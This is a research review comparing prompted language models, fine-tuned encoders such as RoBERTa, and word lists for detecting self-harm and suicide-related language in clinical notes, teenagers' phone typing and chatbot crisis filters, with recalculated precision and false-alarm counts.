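For every 100 notes that recorded self-harm, Gemma missed about 9 and raised about 8 false alarms, while RoBERTa missed 19 and raised about 5. The abstract gives Gemma's recall as 0.92. Gemma had a clear advantage even though it had no task-specific training.

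Gemma's weighted F1 across all the labels was 0.88 (0.84–0.92). The abstract gives RoBERTa's as 0.85, but the results table lists 0.85 as its weighted precision and 0.83 (0.78–0.88) as its F1. The gap is modest with either figure. About half the weight in this average goes to notes without self-harm, which both models classified well.

The abstract's claim that Gemma outperformed RoBERTa "across all categories" is true of F1 but not of recall. The test set had 51 notes recording recent self-harm. The published rates imply that Gemma found 38 of them with about 7 false alarms, and that RoBERTa found 44 with about 22. A service that wanted to contact everyone who had recently self-harmed would have missed 13 notes with Gemma and 7 with RoBERTa.

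The researchers then simplified the task to deciding whether a note records recent self-harm. They retrained RoBERTa for this task but kept Gemma's original prompt and converted its answers to yes or no.

| Recent self-harm, yes or no | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.79 (0.68–0.90) | 0.82 (0.71–0.92) | 0.93 (0.89–0.96) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.77 (0.64–0.89) | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) |

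RoBERTa's lead over Gemma looks small on weighted F1, mostly because 201 of the notes scored were in the easier "other" class. The gap is larger in missed cases. RoBERTa missed about 9 of the 51 notes it should have flagged and Gemma missed about 14, while each raised about 11 false alarms. With so few notes, the difference could be due to chance. RoBERTa also had the advantage of training on this exact question, whereas nobody rewrote Gemma's prompt for it.

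Gemma's precision on recent self-harm fell from 0.84 to 0.77, although converting the old answers should not have added false alarms. The binary results also cover 252 notes, while the paper describes a test set of 268. The two tables may come from separate runs or from slightly different sets of notes.

The researchers read through Gemma's errors and found that it sometimes overlooked self-harm mentioned briefly in a long account of a patient's life. It also tended to treat vague phrases such as "a few weeks ago" as not recent, although a few weeks is well within 90 days. A prompt that told the model to count vague timing as recent might recover some of these cases, but with more false alarms. In other notes, Gemma mistook standard risk-assessment wording for a record of actual self-harm.

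### Why the rare timing labels favoured Gemma

Of the 1,352 notes, 252 were labelled "recent" but only 90 "historical" and 77 "unknown", so the training set had roughly 70 historical examples and 60 with unknown timing. Doubling the training data raised RoBERTa's recall on historical self-harm only from 7% to 11%, and RoBERTa never found a note with unknown timing.

RoBERTa may have defaulted to "recent", much as the encoders in the simulated conversations seem to have defaulted to "moderate". About 60% of the timing labels in this collection are "recent", so a model that recognised self-harm but couldn't determine when it happened would be right most often by labelling every such note "recent". Its precision on recent self-harm would then be about 60%, and it would find none of the cases labelled "historical" or "unknown".

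RoBERTa came close to this pattern, with 67% precision on recent self-harm and almost no success on the other two labels. But it must have learned something about timing, because its recall stayed at 0.82 and its precision improved after retraining on the simpler question.

Gemma could work from the definition in its prompt, so it did not need dozens of examples to learn that an overdose in 2009 is historical. It still did poorly on the rare labels. About half of its "historical" labels and two thirds of its "unknown" labels were wrong. The intervals are wide because the test set probably had fewer than 20 notes for each of these labels.

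### Common and rare circumstances in violent-death records

*Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) uses a far larger collection of records, large enough to show how the gap changes with the number of training examples. The records are reports on suicides from the National Violent Death Reporting System in the United States. Coroners, medical examiners and police write the reports, and trained staff code them for circumstances such as a job problem or an argument. Because the models extract facts after a death, the study is useful here only as a comparison of the two methods, not as a test of screening living people.

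The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 191,696 reports and compared it with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on 25 circumstances. They gave GPT-5.2 either just the name of the circumstance or a longer prompt with the official coding rules. They chose between the two prompts using a simple formula based on the coding manual's examples of what not to code. The table shows some of the results.

| Circumstance | Positive training cases | RoBERTa F1 | GPT-5.2 F1 |
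|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse or neglect | 182 | 0.131 | 0.894 |
| Caregiver burden | 322 | 0.496 | 0.954 |
| Change in living situation | 402 | 0.481 | 0.845 |
| Not following treatment | 2,316 | 0.692 | 0.879 |
| Suicide of friend or relative | 4,189 | 0.936 | 0.970 |
| Argument | 28,438 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Physical health problem | 37,582 | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Depressed mood | 61,249 | 0.839 | 0.797 |

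GPT-5.2 beat RoBERTa on all 15 circumstances with fewer than 5,000 training cases, although one win was by default because there were too few cases to test RoBERTa. RoBERTa won four of the ten more common circumstances. Average F1 across the circumstances was 0.893 for GPT-5.2 and 0.800 for RoBERTa. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.878 and the older Llama-3 70B averaged 0.838, both using the longer prompt throughout, so the advantage was not limited to one company's model.

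Each test set had 100 cases and 100 non-cases. RoBERTa's F1 of 0.131 for abuse or neglect means it found only about 7 of the 100 cases, assuming it raised no false alarms. The researchers had given rare labels extra weight in training, but this evidently wasn't enough.

The written rules greatly improved results where a category's name was misleading. "Household substance abuse" applies only if the victim was a child and someone else in the same home used the substance. Given only the name, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any mention of drugs or alcohol. Adding the rules raised its F1 from 0.309 to 0.812. For "other addiction", however, the longer prompt lowered F1 from 0.784 to 0.675, perhaps because the model applied the manual's examples too literally.

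Martin and colleagues deliberately left out circumstances that a keyword search could find, and a fine-tuned model might have done well on those. The test sets were also balanced, so they don't show how many false alarms a model would raise when a circumstance is rare. With a recall and specificity of 89%, a model that searched 191,696 reports for 182 cases of abuse or neglect would raise roughly 21,000 false alarms.

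The reference labels are imperfect too. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025) had experts review cases from the same reporting system where a language model disagreed with the official coding. The experts found an inconsistency between the report and the coded data in 38% of these cases.

### Self-harm that never reached the test

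Gemma 3 4B chose the candidate notes in the Oxford study, so the annotators never saw any self-harm that it had missed. The measured recall of Gemma 3 27B and RoBERTa therefore covers only cases that Gemma 3 4B had detected, and the two models' recall across all cases may well be lower.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the 1,000 patients had a typical number of notes, they had about 119,000 in total, and the small model left about 107,000 unflagged. At most 31% of the annotated notes recorded an act of self-harm, which suggests about 3,600 such notes among the 11,655 flagged. If one in 1,000 of the unflagged notes also recorded self-harm, the small model found 97% of all such notes. If one in 100 did, it found only 77%, and a hospital that ran the two Gemma models in sequence would find about 70%.

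Nobody knows which figure is closer. The small model flagged many notes that didn't mention self-harm, which suggests its threshold for flagging was fairly low. But the notes it missed were presumably the subtle ones, and a larger model from the same family might miss them too.

Kormilitzin and colleagues worry that the selection could favour Gemma over RoBERTa, but reply that the filter removed easy notes without self-harm and that RoBERTa still did better on the simplified task. They also warn that false alarms will be a bigger burden in ordinary records, where self-harm is rarer. Neither point addresses the cases the filter overlooked. They describe their random draw of 1,352 notes as a way to reduce selection bias, but they drew only from flagged notes, so the sample still excludes the unflagged ones. Annotating a truly random sample, as they propose for future work, would directly measure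 how many cases the filter misses.

Researchers in Melbourne made that measurement on emergency triage notes in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen led the primary care study). They had 1.4 million notes from three hospitals, all labelled by people, and between 1.1% and 1.7% recorded self-harm. A prompted gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the GPT-OSS 120B used in the primary care study, screened the notes and kept any it marked "yes" or "unsure". Its recall was between 0.967 and 0.984.

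This result is encouraging for filters of this kind, but it isn't conclusive for Oxford. The Melbourne model has five times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B. A triage note also gives the reason for the visit in a line or two, so self-harm is hard to overlook, while a psychiatric note may mention it only in passing.

Filtering was only the first of three steps in Melbourne. In the second, the same model examined each remaining note for an act, an injury, a method, timing and intent. In the third, a logistic regression, trained on labelled notes and the model's written reasoning, made the final decision. These approximate counts, calculated from the published rates, are for the Royal Melbourne Hospital from 2018 to 2022, where 5,593 notes recorded self-harm:

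| After step | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompted screening | 5,410 | 180 | 17,900 |
| 2. Prompted examination | 5,100 | 500 | 6,400 |
| 3. Trained classifier | 4,470 | 1,120 | 770 |

The trained classifier removed most of the remaining false alarms but more than doubled the number of missed cases. The researchers had chosen its threshold to maximise F1, and a lower threshold would have kept more cases. Prompting alone missed far fewer cases, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

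Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, an encoder adapted to medical text, on about 79,000 notes. They compared it with the three-step system by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On notes from the later years at the hospital that supplied the training data, ClinicalBERT and the three-step system scored almost the same, at 0.874 and 0.881. At Sunshine Hospital, in the same city, ClinicalBERT dropped to 0.737 and the three-step system to 0.816. A hospital that adopts a classifier trained elsewhere should expect to check it on its own notes.

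*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, 2026) compared a prompted Llama-3.3-70B with a small medical model that converted sentences to numbers and matched them to labelled examples. The study covered 3,828 children's emergency visits in California for which staff had recorded some sign of a mental-health problem. Human reviewers read the records of every visit, so no language model chose the test cases. On these records, the small model ranked visits slightly better than the general-purpose Llama model, which is hundreds of times larger. Its AUROC was 0.970 (0.964–0.977), against 0.962 (0.955–0.969) for Llama and 0.865 for diagnostic codes and the stated reason for the visit.

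### Keeping patient notes inside the hospital

The Oxford researchers did not test GPT or Claude because using them normally means sending text to the supplier's servers. Psychiatric notes are among the most sensitive records a hospital holds, and removing names may not hide a patient's identity when a note describes their family, job and a recent crisis. The hospital would then have to rely on the supplier's promises about who can read the text, how long it is stored and whether it will be used to train other models.

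Privacy rules allow some commercial services. NHS England tells staff to involve their information governance lead, data protection officer and Caldicott Guardian (the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality) in any decision to adopt AI or share data to develop it. It also has guidance on using Microsoft's Copilot, a commercial assistant. Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI* reports that New Zealand's health service forbids staff to enter patient information into unapproved models, which leaves room for approved ones. In the United States, *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used an institutional version of GPT-4o Mini that complied with the country's health privacy law and kept the study's data out of model training. In practice, privacy rules exclude ordinary public chatbots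 and any service without a suitable contract, and approval for other services can take a long time.

Gemma and a fine-tuned RoBERTa can both run behind the hospital's firewall, so privacy is no reason to prefer one to the other, though RoBERTa needs far less computing power.

Running Gemma 3 27B mainly requires memory on a graphics processor. The model takes up 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in about four bits usually causes some loss of quality but reduces the size to 14.1 GB, according to Google's figures in Willison's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (2025). This version fits on a desktop graphics card with 24 GB, according to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*.

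Kormilitzin and colleagues ran a four-bit version of the model on a machine with a 16 GB graphics processor. They report the model's size as 10.6 GB, which seems too low for 27 billion parameters at four bits each. The machine was rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud, inside the trust's secure environment, so "local" here means under the trust's control but not necessarily in its building.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle than memory. If each note took five seconds, processing the trust's 5.2 million notes would take about ten months. Keeping up with new notes is much easier. In Melbourne, Chen and colleagues estimated that their system would process a hospital's 260 to 300 daily triage notes in just over two minutes, although those notes were very short and the graphics processor had 80 GB of memory.

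Google has since released Gemma 4, which Android Authority lists in sizes up to 31 billion parameters. No published study seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with Gemma 4 or any of the strongest models of late 2026.

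## Teenagers' phone messages: screening when one entry in 230 is positive

Psychiatric notes often mention self-harm, but teenagers rarely type anything about suicide on their phones. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, published in June 2026, compared a word list built for this age group with a prompted GPT-4o mini on 171,468 entries typed by 22 high-risk teenagers. Of these entries, 749 (0.44%, or about one in 230) were suicide-related. Both methods found the same share of the suicide-related entries, but GPT-4o mini raised more than twice as many false alarms.

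A program checks each entry for the words and phrases on the word list. The list is not a language model and has no trained parameters. It represents the smallest kind of domain-tuned tool here because the researchers adapted it by hand to the way teenagers write.

### What the phones recorded

The participants installed an app called EARS, which saved what they typed in any other app, including messages, web searches and notes. It did not record incoming messages. Software then split the typing into entries wherever the person paused or changed apps.

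Collecting text this way requires no effort from the teenager. This matters because people may be less likely to answer survey prompts during a suicidal crisis, as Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports on five teenagers in the days before they went into hospital. On average, typed text was available for 96% of those days and survey answers for only 33%.

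The labelled entries came from 22 teenagers aged 13 to 18. Eleven were in MAPS, a study of teenagers with psychiatric disorders, many of them suicidal. The other 11 were in PREDICT, a study of depression, and had reported the most severe suicidal thoughts of its participants. The MAPS group typed about 660 of the 749 suicide-related entries, so the results depend heavily on how those 11 teenagers write.

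Two trained people labelled every entry, and a third settled their disagreements. Unlike in the Oxford study of psychiatric notes, no model filtered the entries first, so the measured recall covers everything the teenagers typed. However, the suicide-related label was broad and included jokes, exaggerations and remarks about other people's suicides.

### The word list and the prompt

The researchers built the list by combining terms from earlier lists and revising them using 12,000 other MAPS entries and posts from Reddit forums about suicide and depression. They added slang and deliberate misspellings. Many words associated with suicide also have everyday meanings, so the list often requires a whole phrase, or two particular words in the same entry. Some short abbreviations count only when they stand alone, so the program doesn't match them inside longer words.

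The researchers gave the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini a condensed copy of the labellers' manual and eight worked examples, and the model answered yes or no for each entry. They had also tried prompts without examples, but these did not clearly separate suicide-related language from general talk about depression or anxiety.

The comparison somewhat favours the list, since the researchers had refined it on thousands of entries from one of the same cohorts. They did not fine-tune a language model, because sharing it might have exposed the participants' texts. The list's results also depended partly on a language model, since GPT-3.5 had corrected the spelling in the MAPS test entries.

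### Equal recall, but twice the false alarms

Both tools had a recall of 0.86. Precision was 0.57 for the list and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini, and specificity was above 0.98 for both. These rates imply the following approximate counts:

| | Youth word list | GPT-4o mini | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found (of 749) | 644 | 644 | 0 |
| Missed | 105 | 105 | 749 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,150 | 0 |
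| Specificity | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 99.65% | 99.27% | 99.56% |

GPT-4o mini found six in seven of the suicide-related entries, but it gave about 1,250 wrong answers. A program that flagged nothing would have given 749, so that program would have been slightly more accurate. The list was slightly more accurate than flagging nothing because more than half of its flags were right.

The list wrongly flagged about one ordinary entry in 350, and GPT-4o mini about one in 150. The difference in specificity is small, but there were 228 ordinary entries for every suicide-related one, so GPT-4o mini produced about 660 more false alarms.

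The two tools had equal recall but may have missed different entries. If so, a service that acted on a flag from either would miss fewer than 105 entries. It would also have to deal with between 1,150 and 1,640 false alarms.

The 95% intervals for precision are well apart, at 53% to 59% for the list and 34% to 38% for GPT-4o mini, but they are probably too narrow. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the data, apparently entry by entry, but entries from the same person tend to be alike, and performance varied widely between teenagers.

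Two older lists, developed for a crisis text line and a mental-health chat service, did worse than both the youth list and GPT-4o mini. The youth list seems to have done better because it closely fits teenagers' language.

### Newer models on equally rare language

A newer general-purpose model might raise fewer false alarms. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tweets containing slang words that can refer to opioids but usually don't. For one of these words, only 28 of 5,895 tweets (0.5%) were about opioids, which is close to the share of positive entries in the phone study.

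| Model | Found (of 28) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 25 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 27 | 45 | 38% |

The results for GPT-5 and Claude show that a prompted model can be precise even when positives are this rare. All five of GPT-5's false alarms were tweets that the human labeller had marked "unsure". Gemini found two more relevant tweets than GPT-5 but raised nine times as many false alarms, so a recent model is not necessarily precise.

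The task was narrower than screening everything a teenager types, because the models only had to work out what one known word meant. They were also prompted to reason about each tweet before answering. The word-list approach flagged every tweet that contained the word, so it performed very poorly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat a list as carefully adapted as the youth suicide list.

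Language models handle changes in slang better than word lists do. Carpenter and colleagues took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, and replaced the slang with Pokémon names. One word list's recall dropped from 95% to 10%. The language models' recall also fell, but still averaged 59%, and at least 92% of the tweets each model flagged were about opioids. Teenagers who know that someone is monitoring them may change their vocabulary, so a word list for them would need regular updates.

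No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on teenagers' typed entries.

### Thirty-four positive entries among younger children

The researchers also tried the list on everything that 30 children aged 8 to 16 had typed during a follow-up study of early childhood depression. Only 34 of their 54,221 entries (0.06%) were suicide-related. The list's F1 was 0.40, down from 0.68 among the older teenagers. The researchers did not test GPT-4o mini on this group because the staff who could read the children's texts had no access to the secure version of the model.

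Because positives were also much rarer, the drop in F1 does not mean that the list was worse at recognising younger children's language. Even with the same recall and specificity as before, the list would have found 29 of the 34 positive entries and raised about 155 false alarms, giving a precision of 16% and an F1 of 0.27.

The actual F1 was higher, at 0.40, so the difference in prevalence is more than enough to explain the decline. If recall was still 0.86, the list raised about 80 false alarms, or one for every 660 ordinary entries, which is about half the rate among the teenagers. With so few positive entries, however, the interval for F1 is wide, from 0.28 to 0.54.

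### Suicide-related words and suicide risk

A tool can correctly detect suicide-related language and still flag a teenager who is in no danger. To find out what teenagers meant by such language, the researchers ran the list on all 2.14 million MAPS entries, and it flagged 8,247. Staff who did not know the participants' psychiatric histories read every flagged entry and judged 4,399 (53%) to be suicide-related.

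The staff then labelled what each entry was about, whom it concerned and what time it referred to. An estimated 20.2% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or hyperbole. Only 14.5% expressed the writer's own authentic, current and active suicidal ideation or behaviour, a category that also includes requests for help. "Active" means thoughts of killing oneself, as opposed to a passive wish to be dead. Other entries were about a friend, a celebrity's death, a film or game, or the writer's own past, and some offered support to someone else.

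"Authentic" here means that staff did not read the entry as a joke or exaggeration. It is not a clinical judgement of danger. Clinicians on the staff reported that, without broader context, they could not easily tell true suicidal intent from an attempt to get attention, even in serious statements.

The 14.5% is an average that allows for some teenagers typing far more than others. Treating it as a share of all the entries gives a rough idea of scale:

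- About 640 of the 8,247 flagged entries expressed authentic, current suicidality, so a reviewer would read about 13 flags to find one.
- If the 22 teenagers in the first test wrote in a similar way, about one in 1,600 of their entries would qualify, compared with one in 230 for suicide-related language in general.

Precision is therefore 57% for suicide-related language but roughly 8% for the statements that most need a response. Some of the other entries may matter too, because a joke can come from someone who is vulnerable, and nobody yet knows which kinds of suicide-related language, if any, predict a crisis in the following days.

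### Separating disclosures from jokes

A word list can't be used to judge intent, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini for this second task. For each of the 8,247 flagged entries, the prompt included three worked examples and up to 100 other entries the teenager had typed within an hour of it. The model classified each flagged entry by whether it was first-person, current and authentic.

Its recall was 0.65 and its precision 0.34, so with about 640 true cases it found roughly 415, missed 225 and raised 800 false alarms. A reviewer would read about 1,200 entries instead of 8,247, but would never see a third of the authentic statements that the list had flagged. The list also misses about 14% of suicide-related entries. If it misses authentic statements at the same rate, the two steps together would find only about 56% of them.

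Many of the model's errors came from expressions that teenagers use both to complain about small annoyances and to say they are suicidal. A friend's reply often makes the meaning clear, but EARS recorded only one side of each conversation.

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) used both sides of private Instagram conversations donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. Every conversation contained language about self-harm or suicide. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to distinguish people's disclosures about themselves from remarks about others and from hyperbole.

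On single messages, DistilBERT recognised 73% of personal disclosures. With a stretch of conversation as input, usually 15 to 20 messages, its recall rose to 79% and its precision fell from 86% to 83%. Its most common and most dangerous mistake was labelling personal disclosures as hyperbole, which accounted for 39 of the 83 misclassified cases that Qadir and colleagues list.

DistilBERT's scores are much better than GPT-4o mini's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Disclosures were much more common in the Instagram data, though Qadir and colleagues give conflicting figures. In their text, they count 1,262 of the 2,019 conversation segments as disclosures, but in a table they count 498 and list 1,262 as hyperbole. Their category also includes self-harm, not just suicide. Still, the improvement with context suggests that GPT-4o mini might have done better if it had been given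 the replies.

### From single entries to individual teenagers

A screener could also add up a teenager's flags over several months instead of reacting to each one. The researchers checked whether participants who had ever had suicidal thoughts or behaviour had entries flagged more often than those who had not. They reported this as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that an entry is flagged in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

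| Entries counted | Odds ratio, MAPS | Odds ratio, PREDICT |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the list | 1.33 (1.05–1.67) | 1.35 (1.08–1.69) |
| Flagged by the list, then by GPT-4o mini | 2.70 (1.61–4.51) | 2.38 (1.47–3.83) |
| Judged suicide-related by staff | 1.93 (1.28–2.94) | – |
| Judged authentic, current and first-person by staff | 3.27 (1.63–6.55) | – |
| Judged a joke or hyperbole by staff | 0.98 (0.59–1.64) | – |

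Adding GPT-4o mini roughly doubled the odds ratio in MAPS, even though the model was often wrong about individual entries. Jokes were equally common in both groups, so removing many of them makes the remaining flags more informative. Individual mistakes also matter less in a count built from thousands of entries, but they matter a great deal if each flag triggers a call to the teenager or their parents.

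These odds ratios describe differences between groups. The histories cover participants' whole lives, so a teenager who attempted suicide three years ago counts the same as one who is in danger now. The combined method was also more strongly associated than the list alone with the severity of participants' suicidal thoughts at enrollment, but the improvement was clear only in MAPS.

The list flagged more entries from girls, White participants, younger adolescents and those in sexual or gender minorities. The researchers could not tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or whether the list matched their wording better.

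To see whether flags increase before a crisis, Treves and colleagues applied the same list to five MAPS participants who had been hospitalised for suicidal behaviour or intent. In four of the five, suicide-related language rose above the person's usual level in the ten days before admission. One girl used it 11 times as often as usual on the day before she was admitted.

But the participants' suicide-related language sometimes rose at other times too. All five were hospitalized, so the study can't show how often similar increases occur in teenagers who never have a crisis. The list also missed some important events. Clinicians reading one boy's messages could infer that his friend was suicidal, but the boy never used explicit words for it. The automated tools largely missed conflicts with friends and family, because these emerged over many messages.

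More capable models with more context may still struggle to infer how a teenager feels. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on Instagram messages from 80 adolescents, this time with both sides of each conversation. The models predicted how the teenagers had answered eight questionnaires about their social lives and wellbeing. None of the questionnaires included a direct question about how suicidal the teenager was.

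The predictions were most useful for things that show up directly in messages. With the better of two search methods, predictions of how often the teenagers communicated online about mental health, suicide or self-harm had a correlation of 0.38 with their own answers. The correlation was 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. On the other five questionnaires, which included social support, sleep and belonging, the predictions barely distinguished one teenager from another.

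Some predictions looked good only because most teenagers gave similar answers. For bad experiences with peers, the predicted scores averaged about 90% on a scale where 100% is a perfect match, but the models were poor at identifying which teenagers had the worst experiences. Ding and colleagues also found that the models often treated a supportive message as evidence that the teenager felt supported, even when the teenager had reported the opposite.

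## Crisis filters for chatbots: a purpose-built filter against general safety filters

Companies that run chatbots also have to screen what people type and react within seconds. Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's figure of roughly 1.2 million people a week who indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. Many companies therefore add a safety filter, or guardrail, a separate model that screens each message to determine whether to offer crisis help.

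*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter made for mental-health crises with two general safety filters. Of 900 simulated crisis messages, the purpose-built filter missed 9, NVIDIA's missed 217 and OpenAI's missed 523. However, the messages were fairly easy to classify, and the company that made the purpose-built filter ran the test.

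### What a crisis filter does

A filter reads the user's latest message, sometimes along with the earlier conversation, and assigns it a label such as "safe" or "self-harm". The company's software then acts on the label. Google's Gemini app displays crisis hotlines, rather than just ending the conversation, when its system detects a possible risk of self-harm, according to HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026). The mental-health company SonderMind (2026) uses three outcomes: the conversation continues normally, it continues with resources shown, or the chatbot is blocked in high-risk situations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot, Ash, whose classifier triggers a banner with crisis contacts.

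Some filters check the chatbot's replies instead. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces a small fine-tuned BERT that looks for replies encouraging or assisting suicide. The model's recall was about 0.89 on a small handcrafted set of indirect and coded examples. The filter is useful, but it won't identify a person in crisis if the chatbot's reply is harmless.

### A prompted specialist and a fine-tuned generalist

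The purpose-built filter comes from Verily, a health technology company. It is a GPT-type model with a detailed clinical prompt, and the paper mentions no fine-tuning. It first decides whether a message shows a crisis and then sorts crises into eight types: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others.

NVIDIA fine-tuned its 8-billion-parameter filter to recognise 23 categories of unsafe content, most of which have little to do with mental health. OpenAI built its moderation model on GPT-4o, and it covers 13 categories. Only the purpose-built filter specialises in mental-health crises, and it is a prompted general-purpose model rather than a small fine-tuned one.

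Nelson and colleagues used language models to write 1,800 short messages and took another 794 human-written messages from a public NVIDIA dataset. Half of the messages in each set were crises. Two clinicians labelled each set.

| Messages | Filter | Recall | Specificity | Missed crises | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's (900 crises, 900 others) | Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 9 | 7 |
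| | NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 217 | 220 |
| | OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 523 | 1 |
| NVIDIA's (397 crises, 397 others) | Verily | 0.982 | 0.859 | 7 | 56 |
| | NVIDIA | 0.907 | 0.886 | 37 | 45 |
| | OpenAI | 0.882 | 0.899 | 47 | 40 |

The Verily filter had significantly higher recall than both general filters on both sets. On NVIDIA's messages, it also raised the most false alarms, although the three filters' specificities did not differ significantly there.

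Some of the general filters' misses reflect what their makers designed them to find. OpenAI's model caught only 10% of messages about neglect and 21% of those about psychosis, neither of which is among its categories. But it also missed 41 of the 126 messages about suicide, a subject it does cover, and NVIDIA's filter missed 30. The Verily filter failed to flag three of them. (Its other six misses were five messages about eating disorders and one about neglect.)

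OpenAI's model seems to have a very high threshold for flagging, but it also returns a score for each category, so a developer could set a lower threshold and catch more crises. Nelson and colleagues report results only for the built-in yes-or-no flag, which may make the model look less capable than it is.

### Precision when 2% of messages are crises

Half the messages in both tests were crises, a far higher share than a real service would see. Nelson and colleagues therefore used the formula linking precision to prevalence to project how the filters would do if only 2% were crises. Among 10,000 messages, 200 would then be crises and 9,800 would not. With its results on Verily's messages, the Verily filter would find 0.990 × 200 = 198 crises and raise 0.008 × 9,800 ≈ 78 false alarms:

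precision = 198 / (198 + 78) ≈ 0.72

The published figure is 0.716. The same calculation gives these results for all three filters:

| Rates taken from | Filter | Found (of 200) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's messages | Verily | 198 | 78 | 0.716 |
| | NVIDIA | 152 | 2,391 | 0.060 |
| | OpenAI | 84 | 10 | 0.895 |
| NVIDIA's messages | Verily | 196 | 1,382 | 0.124 |
| | NVIDIA | 181 | 1,117 | 0.140 |
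| | OpenAI | 176 | 990 | 0.151 |

On Verily's messages, OpenAI's model has the highest precision but would miss 116 of the 200 crises. Its precision is also uncertain (95% interval 0.72 to 0.99) because it depends on a single false alarm among 900 messages.

The Verily filter's precision falls from 72% to 12% when it is tested on NVIDIA's messages instead, which means about seven false alarms for every crisis found. Its recall hardly changes. The drop in precision comes almost entirely from the non-crisis messages, so it depends heavily on what those messages were about.

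### Appointments, insurance and explicit crises

The non-crisis messages in Verily's set are mostly about health logistics, such as booking appointments, asking about insurance or understanding lab results. In 91% of the crisis messages, the danger is explicit. Telling these two groups apart is much easier than distinguishing a person in danger from someone who is grieving, describing a suicide attempt from years ago or exaggerating about a bad day at work. NVIDIA's non-crisis messages came from a mental-health subset and were presumably closer in subject to the crisis messages, which would explain the extra false alarms.

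Oddly, NVIDIA's filter flagged 220 messages about such routine matters. The paper doesn't specify which of the 23 categories these flags belonged to. Some may have been unrelated to a crisis, since a general filter may also flag personal information or requests for medical advice.

Eight of the nine researchers, including both clinicians who labelled the messages, report working for Verily and holding equity in it. Verily also decided what counts as a crisis, wrote the prompt and designed the test, so the purpose-built filter's definition of a crisis was likely to match the labels, an advantage a general filter did not have.

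NVIDIA's messages are a better check, but some of them had been used to train NVIDIA's filter, which probably inflated its score. The clinicians also changed the original labels on 55 of the 794 messages, which could have lowered the filter's score if it had learned the original labels. The paper gives no results with the original labels.

The Verily filter's higher recall is fairly convincing because it held up on messages the company had not written. The evidence that the filter raises fewer false alarms is weak. Nelson and colleagues recommend that people review its alerts, and they note that they tested only single messages, although guardrails fail more often in longer conversations.

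The comparison suggests that a good prompt can specialise a model for crisis detection, which developers usually do by fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning for general safety is a poor substitute for either method. But the Verily filter uses a different underlying model from the others, as well as a different prompt. Testing that model with a plain prompt would have shown how much the clinical instructions contributed.

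No published study seems to have tested the Verily filter independently, but researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested the suicide-crisis alerts in ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that the alerts appeared inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm.

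### Small crisis classifiers from 2026

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, another health technology company, took the more familiar approach of fine-tuning small models for the task. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, a general safety filter, on 5,812 user messages from simulated therapy conversations. A larger language model had labelled the messages as safe, self-harm or harm to others.

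For the test, psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled each message as safe or unsafe. Only 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) were unsafe, which makes this test more realistic than one with equal numbers of each. The safe messages included ordinary therapy topics, such as depression without suicidal thoughts.

The researchers set each filter's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe messages and then compared the false alarms. The counts below are calculated from their rates.

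| Filter | False-alarm rate at 90% recall | False alarms (of 1,092 safe messages) | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 34 | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 45 | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 72 | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 92 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 15.0% | 164 | 25.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 898 | 93.1% |

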